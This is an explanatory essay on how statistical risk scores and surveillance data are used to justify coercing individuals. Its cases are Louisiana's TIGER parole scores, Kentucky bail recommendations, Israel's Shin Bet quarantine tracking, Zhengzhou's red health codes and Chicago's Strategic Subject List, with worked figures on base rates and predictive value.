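# When Population-Level Predictive Models Are Used to Justify Coercion of Individuals

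## How a forecast about many people becomes an order to one

Public bodies use statistical models to help decide whom to detain, investigate, visit, tag or quarantine. Analysts build such a model from the records of many people. They look for traits that went together with some event in the past, such as a new arrest or a child's removal from home, and use those traits to estimate how likely the event is for somebody new. The number or grade that comes out is a risk score. If the state then does something to the person that he or she may not refuse, that act is a coercive intervention. The practice is not new: Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*

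Calvin Alexander, a prisoner in Louisiana, had a parole hearing scheduled for September 2024. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible, Verite News and ProPublica reported in 2025. TIGER, the state's computerized scoring system, had rated him a moderate risk for reoffending, and a 2024 law allows only prisoners with a low rating to go before the parole board. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings, though some of them could not have applied for parole anyway.

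Alexander had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, but the score includes none of this. It is based mostly on the past: the crimes, work history, age at first arrest and any earlier loss of parole. Decades ago Alexander had broken parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and this counted heavily against him. Officials told him that nothing he did could change the result.

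### From old records to an order

The process that led to this letter begins with records that somebody kept for another reason. Hospitals, for example, log costs so they can send bills. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that most institutional data exists for administration, not forecasting. Earlier decisions also leave gaps in the data. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) had to work around the fact that a court learns what a defendant does on release only if a judge releases him.

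Next, the designers choose what the model should predict. The harm that matters is rarely in the database, so they pick a recorded event to stand in for it, called a proxy outcome. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the substitutions in eight prominent systems. The makers of COMPAS, a commercial tool for American courts, used re-arrest within two years or a missed court date as the proxy for "pretrial risk". The makers of ImpactPro, a tool that picks patients for extra care, used healthcare costs as the proxy for medical need, although people with poor access to care can cost little and still be ill. Re-arrest is similarly flawed because it depends on where the police were looking as well as on what the person did.

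Even choosing which crime to predict is a policy decision, and it makes a large difference to the numbers. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the re-arrest rate among American defendants awaiting trial at 20 to 30 percent for any offence and 2 to 5 percent for a violent felony.

Fitting the model is the most mechanical step. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find that most instruments now in use appear to rest on classical statistics rather than machine learning. The result can be a table of points. Kentucky's, in use from March 2011 to July 2013, had twelve questions and a maximum score of 24. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points to a defendant's score, a past conviction for felony escape added three, a history of drug or alcohol abuse two, and the lack of a verified means of support one. People still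 had to decide which facts could count, as they did in Louisiana when they left out what prisoners do to reform themselves.

The next step is to set a threshold, the score above which officials flag a person or recommend an action. Kentucky treated scores of 0 to 5 as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges saw the label but not the score. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will go on to offend, but also more of those who will not. Data cannot settle how many mistaken flags are acceptable for each correct one, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical. In practice, according to Liu and colleagues, the threshold can be based on a budget or on weighing mistaken flags against missed offenders.

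Thresholds chosen for one population can be wrong for another. The designers of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American pretrial tool, drew on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. Wang and colleagues report that in some of the places that adopted the tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and the thresholds led to too much detention.

Sorting people into groups and deciding what to do with them are separate steps. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, distinguishes the prediction from the recommendation, which attaches an action to a score and could attach a different one. Kentucky is an unusually clean test because its legislature changed the recommendation but not the scoring. In June 2011, it began to recommend no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges then received a recommendation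 of leniency for a defendant with 13 points but not for one with 14.

Lenient decisions rose by about half for low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Part of the rise may have come from the same law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30 to 40 percent increase in cases near the cut-off to the recommendation alone. The recommendation probably had this effect because it reduced the blame judges faced. If a judge frees someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have behaved. Once the legislature has recommended release, it shares the blame if a release goes wrong.

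Last, an official decides, and may override the recommendation. Louisiana's parole board could do so until 2024. In 2021 it heard Alonzo Allen, who had the same TIGER score as Alexander and a similar criminal record. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, a prison warden praised Allen's work on his addictions, and the board voted unanimously to release him. The hearing shows what a board with discretion could consider. Allen had kept the terms of his parole for nearly four years when ProPublica spoke to him, though this does not prove the score wrong, because many people at moderate risk never reoffend.

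The 2024 law took that discretion away for everyone above the threshold. Between August and mid-December of that year, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. ProPublica later counted 185 people paroled in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. The score cannot explain the whole drop, because the same law also required a unanimous vote and three years of clean conduct instead of one, and earlier reforms had already released many prisoners with easier cases.

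Officials also choose, perhaps without noticing, whether to target risk or effect. Targeting risk means selecting the people most likely to have the bad outcome if left alone, while targeting effect means selecting the people whose likelihood of that outcome the intervention would reduce most. Liu and colleagues stress that these can be different people, and a risk score identifies only the first group. Some interventions even raise the risk they respond to. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail makes reoffending more likely. Interventions can also affect later predictions. Police who patrol a district because of its arrest record will make more arrests there, and those arrests will become training data for the next model. This is a feedback loop, in which acting on a prediction creates data that make the same prediction more likely.

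### How often a flag is right

The base rate is the share of a population that has the predicted outcome. A predictive tool's sensitivity is the share of people it flags among those who will have the outcome, and its false positive rate is the share it flags among those who will not. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times as likely the tool is to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who will not.

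An official with a flagged file on the desk needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV). This is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false positive rate f,

PPV = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the population flagged correctly, and the denominator is the share flagged at all. Suppose a tool is applied to 100,000 people and flags 40 percent of those who will have the outcome and 10 percent of the rest, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 4.

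| | Base rate 3% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who will have the outcome | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| People who will not have the outcome | 97,000 | 70,000 |
| False flags | 9,700 | 7,000 |
| All flags | 10,900 | 19,000 |
| Positive predictive value | 11% | 63% |

At a base rate of 3 percent, about one flag in nine is right. At 30 percent, the same tool is right in nearly two flags out of three. These are roughly the base rates of violent re-arrest and of any re-arrest, so whoever picks the outcome largely determines how often the flags will be wrong. The accuracy assumed in the example is realistic. For violent reoffending in Broward County, Florida, Pollanen calculates that COMPAS had a sensitivity of 39.6 percent and a false positive rate of 9.2 percent. The base rate there was 17.3 percent, on a broad definition of the outcome, and 47 percent of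 the flags were right.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. In the 3 percent column, the tool classifies 88.5 percent of people correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 97 percent.

A forecast is calibrated when its stated risks match observed frequencies, so that about 10 percent of people scored at 10 percent have the outcome. If the official's form gave every flagged person in the 3 percent column a risk of 11 percent, the forecast would be perfectly calibrated for that group, even though eight in nine of its members would never have the outcome. An 11 percent risk is informative because it is nearly four times the average, but it is far from "this person will do it". The harm comes when a form replaces the 11 percent with "high risk" and the reader assumes a larger number.

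### Offering, directing, compelling

Whether 11 percent is high enough to act on depends on the action. If a flag leads to an offer of drug treatment, 9,700 people in the example receive an offer they did not need. Some will decline, and the cost is mostly money. If a flag moves a file to the top of an investigator's pile, the person may never know, but it can lead to a visit they are not allowed to refuse. If a flag means detention, 9,700 people lose their liberty to prevent at most 1,200 events. Pollanen strongly criticizes detention on such odds but does not object to models that guide planning or interventions that leave people at liberty.

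A score designed to direct help can later be used to deny release. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University built a risk-scoring tool called TIGER with a $1.75 million federal grant, so that prisons could direct counselling, therapy and job training to the people most likely to return. Using facts that a prisoner cannot change does little harm when the score serves that purpose. From 2018 the parole board saw the scores too, and at first they could help prisoners. In 2021 LSU described how Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years, in part because his score was low. In 2024 the same kind of score became a ground for barring prisoners from parole.

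In pretrial courts too, a prediction that a defendant will miss a court date can support either jail or supervised release. Liu and colleagues note that supervised release has meant counsellors and social services in a pilot in Queens, New York, but electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois.

A state that compels people owes them duties that it would not owe if it were only making an offer. Due process is the legal duty to use fair procedures, such as notice, reasons and a hearing, before or soon after taking someone's liberty or rights. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, challenge it and get it reversed. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) contrasts this with recourse, which is advice on what to change to get a better result next time. Recourse assumes that the decision was sound. Alexander had no recourse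 because he could not change his past, and when the state cancelled his hearing, he lost the chance that Allen had been given to tell the board that the score was wrong.

Giving people a chance to challenge a decision takes staff time. Wang and colleagues argue that adequate means of challenge reduce the savings that lead agencies to buy these predictive systems.

### The case for prediction

Officials have to make forecasts whether or not they use a model. A judge setting bail has to guess what the defendant will do, usually within minutes, and a social worker reading a report of neglect has to guess what will happen to the child if nobody visits. A score should therefore be compared with the guesses officials make without one, which are not good. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe American criminal justice as inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions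 and unequal in its effects. The same judge treats similar cases differently from one day to the next.

In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, bail decisions that followed an algorithm's ranking could cut crime by up to 24.8 percent with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jail population by 42 percent with no rise in crime. In either case, a smaller percentage of Black and Hispanic people would be in jail. Judges seemed to treat noise as signal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while 10 percent did better.

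Critics of statistical tools for predicting reoffending often cite a finding that laypeople matched one such tool. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, reproduced that result but found that algorithms predicted more accurately than people in three other datasets. The gap was widest when people were not told after each guess whether they had been right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

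Other results are less favourable to the tools. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which risk recommendations did not make a judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and in which replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. An algorithm can also discriminate when race is left out of its data. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* reports that in New York City, an algorithm that did not use race recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judge the comparisons between people and algorithms mixed, and the effect of the tools on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions modest at most, so the simulated gains have mostly not appeared in courtrooms.

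The best evidence that a score can improve officials' decisions comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial on 4,681 reports of suspected maltreatment. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent among children in that group, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable rise in harm, though Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample.

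The teams did not simply follow the score, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often than before. Their notes suggest that the score freed them to think about recent changes in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate relies on modelling, because neither the law nor the agency's practice allowed a trial in which the algorithm decided by itself.

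## Quarantine orders from phone data in Israel, with China's health code

Quarantine confines healthy people along with infected ones, because it has to begin before anyone knows who is infected. In March 2020 the Israeli government authorised the General Security Service (Shin Bet), its domestic intelligence agency, to search phone records for people who had been close to a coronavirus patient. The Health Ministry then ordered those people to quarantine at home for two weeks. No other western democracy used counterterrorism surveillance for this purpose, according to *Israel's SIGINT Oversight Ecosystem* (Cahane, 2021), a study of how Israel supervises signals intelligence.

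### From a phone record to an order

Shin Bet already had the data before the coronavirus programme began. A 2002 law lets the prime minister require phone companies to hand over metadata, which shows who called whom, when, and where the phones were, but not what anyone said. Soon after the programme started, two Israeli journalists revealed that the agency had spent nearly two decades gathering this metadata into one huge database. Israelis came to know the system as "the Tool".

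When someone tested positive, the ministry sent the patient's details to Shin Bet. The agency traced the patient's phone over the two weeks before the diagnosis and looked for people who had been within two metres of the patient for at least 15 minutes, according to *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* (2020), a report by Israel's government auditor, the State Comptroller. The Tool could apply this definition only roughly, and the report's full Hebrew text adds that the two-metre limit applied "as far as possible". For each match, Shin Bet gave the ministry the person's name, identity number, phone number and date of birth, with the time and place of the last exposure. Shin Bet did not contact the public itself, and the ministry had no direct access to the Tool.

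This method was simpler than a points table like Kentucky's, because nobody had fitted a model to past infections. A rule treated a location match as a close contact, and a close contact as a possible infection. Either step could be wrong, since some people with a location match had never been near the patient, and many who had been near did not catch the virus.

Errors in the first step were common. The Tool counted people in other flats or on other floors of the same building as close contacts, according to Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021). Other people complained that they had only spoken to a patient on the phone. Cahane suggests this happened because the agency used call records as well as locations.

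The ministry sent each contact a text message. Anyone who ignored it risked a heavy fine or jail, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *12,000 Israelis mistakenly quarantined by Shin Bet's tracking system*. For the first weeks, the police could also ask phone companies for the location of a quarantined person's phone and compare it with the person's address. That power lapsed on 22 April 2020, and the government shelved a bill to renew it.

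### How many contacts were infected

By 3 August 2020 the ministry had sent Shin Bet the details of 62,219 patients, and the agency had examined the contacts of 43,250 of them. It could have examined more if the ministry had always recorded the number of the phone the patient was carrying. The agency located 499,577 contacts, or between 11 and 12 per patient. Of these, 17,719 later tested positive, a positive predictive value of about 3.5 percent.

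Quarantining those 27 people was not always a mistake, because the ministry's rules required quarantine for anyone who had sat beside a patient for an hour, even if that person turned out to be healthy. The ministry also notified fewer people than Shin Bet located. The 3.5 percent includes only infections confirmed by a test. The infected share may have been higher, because a contact who had no symptoms and took no test could have carried the virus undetected.

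Shin Bet told the comptroller in September 2020 that the share had gradually risen to about 4.6 percent. The Health Ministry had a higher figure, 7.3 percent, but had calculated it differently. The ministry counted only the second round of tracking, which began on 1 July, and left out patients' relatives and people the Tool had located more than once. The rise from 3.5 to 7.3 percent is therefore partly due to a change in what the ministry counted.

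Interviewers who asked patients whom they had met did much better, with about 24 percent of the contacts they found in the same period infected. Part of the gap probably comes from whom patients name. The State Comptroller examined 76 interview files from the Jerusalem district and found that 22 patients had named only relatives or nobody. People who live with a patient are especially likely to catch the virus, so a list of mostly relatives will contain many infections.

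Interviews also missed many contacts. Patients named an average of 3.4 contacts to the ministry's interviewers and 4.9 to the army's. The head of the army's tracing unit thought about 20 was realistic with the means available, and suspected that patients were withholding names to spare people quarantine. The interviews were also slow. In about 64 percent of the Jerusalem files, the interviewer started four days or more after the positive test, although the whole process should have taken one or two days.

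The best argument for using the Tool was that it might find people a patient could not name, such as a stranger in a restaurant. The 17,719 infected contacts amounted to 28.5 percent of all the patients the ministry had referred, hence the claim that the tracking found almost 30 percent of confirmed patients. Shin Bet estimated that it had located 40 to 60 percent of those who were not relatives of another patient.

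In July and August 2020, Shin Bet's tracking identified about 300 contacts for every 100 that patients named in interviews, according to the comptroller's wider report, *The State of Israel Response to the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020). If 24 percent of the named contacts and 7.3 percent of the tracked ones were infected, interviews found roughly 24 infected people and tracking found 22. If the rate among tracked contacts was 3.5 percent, tracking found only 10 or 11. So tracking found no more infected people than interviews did, and it sent up to three times as many people into quarantine. But only about 7 percent of all contacts were identified by both methods, so interviewers had probably missed many of the infections that tracking found.

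None of these figures shows how many infections the programme prevented. A message did no good if it arrived after the contact had infected others, or if the contact was a relative who was staying at home anyway. The comptroller found in *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021) that, by late January 2021, 48 percent of Israel's 598,207 confirmed patients had earlier been identified as contacts through one method or the other. He was still recommending that the ministry and Shin Bet work out how much each method contributed.

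### Appealing against a location

People who thought a message was wrong could appeal to the ministry. Under the law of July 2020, the ministry had 24 hours to answer and could ask Shin Bet to check its data again. Appellants had to stay in quarantine until they heard back.

In the first week of the second round, the ministry sent 70,949 messages. About a third of the recipients called its hotline to appeal, more than 3,000 a day, and the lines were overloaded. A ministry official told a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the ministry had released 54 percent of the callers from quarantine, close to 12,000 people. By the ministry's own judgment, at least one in six of that week's orders was wrong. The true proportion was probably higher, because some people with good grounds never appealed or could not get through, but probably below 54 percent, because people who knew they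 had been near a patient had less reason to call.

From 1 July to 26 August 2020, the ministry accepted about 62 percent of objections to quarantine orders, rejected about 13 percent, and closed the rest for other reasons. Those figures may include orders that followed an interview, but Cahane gives a similar acceptance rate, more than 63 percent, for appeals under the phone-tracking law and takes it as evidence that the Tool was inaccurate. The Tool probably was inaccurate, given the neighbours on other floors. Some successful appeals may also reflect leniency, because a ministry employee on the phone could do little to check a caller's account of the day.

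According to The Jerusalem Post's *End Shin Bet surveillance of corona-infected citizens*, the State Comptroller criticised the wording of the messages. He asked the ministry to describe the location findings more precisely and to tell people more about how they were supposed to have met a patient. But the location evidence stayed secret, because Shin Bet did not want to reveal what the Tool could do and the ministry had to protect the patient's identity. A woman who had spent the whole day at home could call the ministry and say so, but she could not see where the Tool had placed her phone or how large the margin of error was. The ministry could not see this either, so it had to ask Shin Bet to check its own finding.

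### What the Supreme Court decided

The programme reached Israel's Supreme Court within days. The government had first asked a Knesset subcommittee to approve it, but the subcommittee refused to do so without proper review, and the outgoing Knesset dissolved before the members decided. The government then used emergency regulations. On 19 March 2020 the court ruled that Shin Bet would have to stop within five days unless the new Knesset set up committees to supervise it. The Knesset did so, and the government replaced the regulations with a decision under the law that governs Shin Bet.

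On 26 April the court ruled in *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020). The law allows the government to give Shin Bet extra tasks that protect "essential national security interests". The judges held that an epidemic could qualify, but only while it posed a severe and immediate danger, and that the government had acted lawfully in March because there had been no time to legislate. That justification weakened with each extension, and to continue, the government had to ask the Knesset for a temporary law. The judges were unanimous on this requirement (Library of Congress, 2020). By two to one, they also ruled that Shin Bet could track journalists only with their consent, to protect their sources.

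President Esther Hayut wrote that the violation of privacy was especially severe because a security service was tracking the country's own residents, and because it used a coercive mechanism that was not entirely transparent. But she required a law mainly because she believed elected representatives should make a decision of this weight. The ruling therefore changed who had to approve the tracking but did nothing about its accuracy.

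The programme lapsed in June as cases fell. It resumed on 1 July under a temporary law, and a fuller law followed later that month. The government could authorise the tracking for up to 21 days at a time if there was no suitable alternative, and had to promote a voluntary phone app that could do the same job. It kept renewing the authorisation. The app had attracted about 900,000 users by August 2020, in a country with 5.6 million smartphones, and in one week more people removed it than installed it. Verfassungsblog argues that the government had little incentive to invest in alternatives while it could rely on Shin Bet.

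The Association for Civil Rights in Israel and other groups went back to court, arguing that the Tool was not fit for detecting close contacts and that better means existed. Adalah, an Arab minority rights group that publicised the case, said the ministry had told about 300,000 people to quarantine since July. At a hearing in early 2021, Justice Isaac Amit spoke of around 400,000 unnecessary quarantines. The Jerusalem Post reported that the judges, who had earlier accepted the ministry's statistics, now questioned an official closely about the assumptions behind them. Justice Neal Hendel asked how far infections would have to fall before the state would limit the tracking, but he got no answer.

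On 1 March 2021 the court left the law in force but ruled that the government had used it unreasonably and disproportionately. From 14 March, Shin Bet could track contacts only when a patient did not cooperate with an interviewer or reported no contacts, and the government had to set clear criteria. The judges noted that Israel now had many more interviewers and that vaccination had changed the situation. Several also stressed the number of mistaken messages. Michigan Public (2021) quoted Amit as saying that Israel was the only Western democracy to have "enlisted its clandestine spy agency" against the virus.

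The exception applied to few people. According to the State Comptroller, about 4,500 of the roughly 720,000 people who tested positive between September 2020 and mid-April 2021, or 0.6 percent, refused to cooperate. By then interviewers were failing to get any contacts in only about 1 percent of cases. The ruling in effect required the state to ask the patient before it searched everybody's phone records, reversing the previous order. In December 2020 the ministers responsible had promised to limit the tracking to patients who did not cooperate, but a third wave of infections followed and they did not do so.

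### Confining many people to stop one

Quarantine can be reasonable even at a low probability of infection, such as 3.5 percent, depending on how long it lasts and how much it prevents. If every contact serves the full term, the number of days of confinement for each infected person isolated is the length of the quarantine divided by the probability of infection. With a 14-day quarantine, the Israeli figures are as follows.

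| Source of contacts | Share who tested positive | Days of confinement per infected person |
|---|---|---|
| Phone tracking, to 3 August 2020 | 3.5% | about 395 |
| Phone tracking, September 2020 update | 4.6% | about 304 |
| Phone tracking, without relatives and duplicates | 7.3% | about 192 |
| Interviews with patients | 24% | about 58 |

More than a year of confinement, shared among 28 people, is a lot to impose to isolate one infected person. It may still be justified when an epidemic is growing, because isolating that person early prevents a whole chain of further infections. When cases are falling and many people have been vaccinated, the chain would probably have been short anyway. The same 3.5 percent could therefore be enough to justify the quarantine orders in one month but not in another, which is why Hendel's unanswered question mattered.

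The alternative to tracking was a general lockdown, which restricts everyone at roughly the average resident's level of risk. On 31 August 2020, about two weeks before Israel began its second lockdown, it had 20,673 active cases in a population of about 9.2 million, or 0.2 percent. A person whom the Tool flagged was about 16 times as likely to be infected as the average resident. Counting untested infections would change both rates, but the difference would still be large. If tracking had made a lockdown unnecessary or shorter, it could have prevented far more loss of liberty than it caused.

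In *Ben Meir*, Justice Hanan Melcer appealed to the precautionary principle, under which the state may act against a possible catastrophe before it has enough evidence to be sure. That was a good argument in March 2020, when nobody knew how well the tracking would work. It was weaker by August, when the state had half a million results to learn from, because the principle doesn't justify ignoring evidence that already exists.

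The case for quarantine at low odds also depends on features that most other forms of detention lack. A virus spreads whatever its carrier intends, so a quarantine order implies no wrongdoing. People serve it at home, it ends on a fixed date, and a test can show fairly soon whether they are infected. Without these features, a 3.5 percent chance of infection would be a very poor reason to confine someone. Even with them, two weeks at home can cost a person wages, and some people received more than one order.

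The argument applies only to people who were actually exposed. Someone on another floor, behind a concrete ceiling, was about as likely to be infected as any other resident, and confining that person prevented almost nothing. Such mistakes were easy to find, often through a short conversation. The comptroller recommended combining the location data with interviews, which would let interviewers ask patients about places they had forgotten. Checking every match before sending a message would have slowed contact tracing, which has to be fast. The ministry could instead have sent each order at once and checked it within a day. The appeal procedure was supposed to work roughly this way, but it needed enough staff to answer calls.

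### Red codes in Zhengzhou

China's health code was a similar but much larger system. From early 2020, local governments gave people a coloured code on their phones, based on factors such as travel, contacts and test results. People with a green code could move about freely, while those with a red code had to quarantine. Guards checked the codes at stations, shops and housing compounds, so a person whose code turned red could hardly go anywhere.

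In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province froze their customers' deposits. Many of the customers lived elsewhere in China, and in June some of them set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Their health codes turned red, although they had not tested positive or been near an outbreak. Their common link was an account at one of the banks.

After a national outcry, Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities announced on 22 June that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 446 had scanned a code on arriving in the city. The other 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them, so the risk of infection from visiting the city could not explain their red codes.

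The authorities disciplined five officials over the red codes, which had in effect punished depositors for trying to protest about their savings. They found that Feng Xianbin, a senior official in the city's epidemic control headquarters, and his colleague Zhang Linlin had decided on the codes without authorisation. Feng lost his posts, and Zhang received a serious party warning and a demotion. Three others who had helped received lesser penalties. All five received party or administrative punishments for breaking the rules on health codes, and the authorities announced no criminal charges.

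Officials in Zhengzhou wanted to keep certain people away, so they bypassed the model of contagion and set the colour of those people's health codes themselves. This worked as they intended, and even a perfectly accurate model would have made no difference. In Israel, by contrast, Shin Bet was trying to find infected people and usually failed, and better location data would have reduced its errors. The Zhengzhou case also differs from altering a tool so that its recommendations suit a policy, since the officials needed no recommendation.

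The officials were able to do this because the people enforcing the codes acted on the colour without seeing the reason for it. A guard at a station could not tell a red code based on a positive test from one based on a bank account. To prevent such misuse, a government has to control who can change a person's status, require a recorded health reason for each change, and let somebody outside the office inspect the records. Israel had some protection because Shin Bet supplied the names but left the orders to the Health Ministry. Melcer also wanted any future law to bar the use of the data in criminal investigations. The Zhengzhou depositors got their explanation because so many of their codes turned red at once that they could compare their cases and make it a national scandal. A person targeted alone would have had a much harder time proving that a red code was not about the virus.

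## Chicago's list of people at risk of gun violence

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people it considered at the highest risk of gun violence. Being on the list had no fixed consequence, unlike a match in Israel's phone records, which led to a fixed order to stay home for two weeks. Each commander had to decide what to do about the people on the list.

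### How the police chose the names

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT) built the model from arrest records. They were following up the sociologist Andrew Papachristos's observation that people who commit crimes with violent associates run a higher risk of violence themselves. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), the main evaluation of the pilot, reports that version 1 used only two numbers. One was the number of people arrested with the subject who later became homicide victims. The other was the number of indirect links, in which someone arrested with the subject was arrested on another occasion with a person who later became a homicide victim.

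The model gave recent links more weight than old ones, and each additional link raised the estimate by more than the previous one. For some people, it estimated the odds of being killed at thousands of times the general public's. Estimates that high probably reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than actual danger, and IIT capped the scale at "500+".

The model estimated how likely a person was to be killed, not how likely he was to shoot someone. A man with no record of violence could get a high score because of who he was with when the police arrested him.

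The police planned to list the 20 highest-scoring people in each of the 22 districts, plus everyone with a score of 500 or more, but a headquarters unit then revised the names using its own intelligence. The 426 people it chose were 96 percent male and 77 percent Black, and their average age at their latest arrest was about 23.

IIT produced six versions. By version 5, the score no longer used links to homicide victims and depended on the person's own history. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) lists the inputs: how often the person had been shot or assaulted, age at the latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, gang affiliation, and whether involvement in crime was rising. Version 6, which came into use in January 2019, left out drug arrests and gang affiliation and sorted people into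 tiers. The predicted outcome had also changed, to involvement in a shooting within 18 months, as either shooter or victim.

Coverage grew greatly because IIT now scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018. A single arrest for speeding could be enough to qualify. Gunshot victims with no arrests got no score. This was a serious gap in a programme meant partly to protect victims, because about a fifth of the people killed in the pilot's first year had no criminal history.

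Few people outside the department knew how long the list was or how it worked. Upturn (2017), a research group, noted that the list's supposed length had ranged from 426 to 30,000. The data became public in June 2017, without names, after a legal battle with the Chicago Sun-Times.

### What commanders did with the names

Headquarters told commanders to use its existing gang programmes where possible, but otherwise left them to their judgment. Saunders and colleagues interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district. In seven districts, officers went looking for listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were to make contact if they happened to notice a listed person, especially one acting suspiciously. The remaining five did some of both.

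The evaluators also watched 48 presentations at Compstat, the meetings where headquarters questions commanders about their results. More than two-thirds of the presentations did not mention the list. When senior officers did offer guidance, one suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences, which led to immediate release, and to find ways to detain them for longer.

DNAinfo's *Top cop says police will begin contacting potential shooters victims* (2013) reported that police in the Austin district, on the West Side, began to deliver "custom notifications" in July 2013. A commander visited a listed person at home to give a warning and offer help. Gorner's *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence* described such a visit to Robert McDaniel, who was 22. The commander, Barbara West, arrived unannounced, told him that she had a folder on him at the office, and warned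 him not to commit any more crimes. Another printing of the story, *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence*, reported that McDaniel had several arrests for minor offences but only one conviction, for a misdemeanour. He was astonished to be on the list, and said he had done nothing that other young people in the neighbourhood had not.

The help on offer, such as job training and social services, was voluntary, but the warning was backed by a threat. Under a police directive quoted in View From The Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, "the highest possible charges will be pursued" if officers later arrested someone who had received a notification. Turning down the services did not remove that threat, so the visit left a person like McDaniel worse off in any future case. The department later extended the visits to every district. In reply to a records request by Martinez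 (*SSL Custom Notifications*, 2017), it estimated that it had issued some 400 letters in the first half of 2017.

Other uses were coercive from the start. ACLU of Illinois (2025) published, among exhibits from a court case, a police order that took effect in January 2016. It describes "call-ins", meetings at which police, social workers and residents urge members of violent groups to stop, and which people on probation or parole can be legally required to attend. The list had begun three years earlier as a forecast of who would be killed, but the order made a place on it one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution, in which police and prosecutors worked together to detain, convict and imprison repeat offenders. During the pilot, officers said they had used such enhanced penalties for very few listed people.

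### What a place on the list changed

The department was unwilling to choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues could not run a randomized trial. They instead used propensity-score matching, which builds a comparison group from similar people who did not receive the treatment. Such people existed because quiet districts filled their places on the list with lower scorers, while headquarters left out some high scorers in other districts.

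The comparison pool consisted of 17,754 unlisted people with at least one link to a homicide victim. The evaluators estimated each person's probability p of being listed, using age, arrest history, links, risk score and other records, and gave each unlisted person a weight of p / (1 − p). People who closely resembled those on the list therefore counted far more than the others. After weighting, the comparison group was as informative as a sample of 273 people. Its average risk score was 209, still below the listed group's 269, and the evaluators adjusted for this difference separately.

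They compared the two groups on five measures of gun violence over the following year. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The intervals were calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Listed people relative to comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
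| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Any gun-violence outcome | 1.18 | 0.66 to 2.13 |

These results provide no evidence that the list protected anyone. But the intervals are wide, and the result for shooting victims is consistent with the risk of being shot falling by more than half or rising by three-quarters.

Citywide homicide counts gave the evaluators little more evidence of the list's effect. They fitted a time-series model to the monthly counts since 2004, which averaged 38, and found 3.9 fewer homicides a month once the list was in use. But when they set the list's start to each of the previous six months instead, they found drops of between 4.1 and 6.3, so killings had already been falling. Protecting the people on the list could hardly have changed the total, because only 3 of the 405 people killed in the following year were on it.

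The only clear difference was in arrests for shootings, and the evidence for it is shaky. Police arrested nine listed people for shootings, compared with five in the matched group, so the ratio of 2.88 partly reflects the statistical adjustment. After a strict correction for testing five outcomes, the difference would fall just short of the usual standard of significance. And because headquarters had used its own intelligence to pick names, it may have chosen people who were more likely to shoot someone than their records suggested.

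If the difference is real, listed people may have shot more people, perhaps in reaction to the attention. Saunders and colleagues doubted this because nobody they interviewed had noticed such an increase, but they could not rule it out. The date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests.

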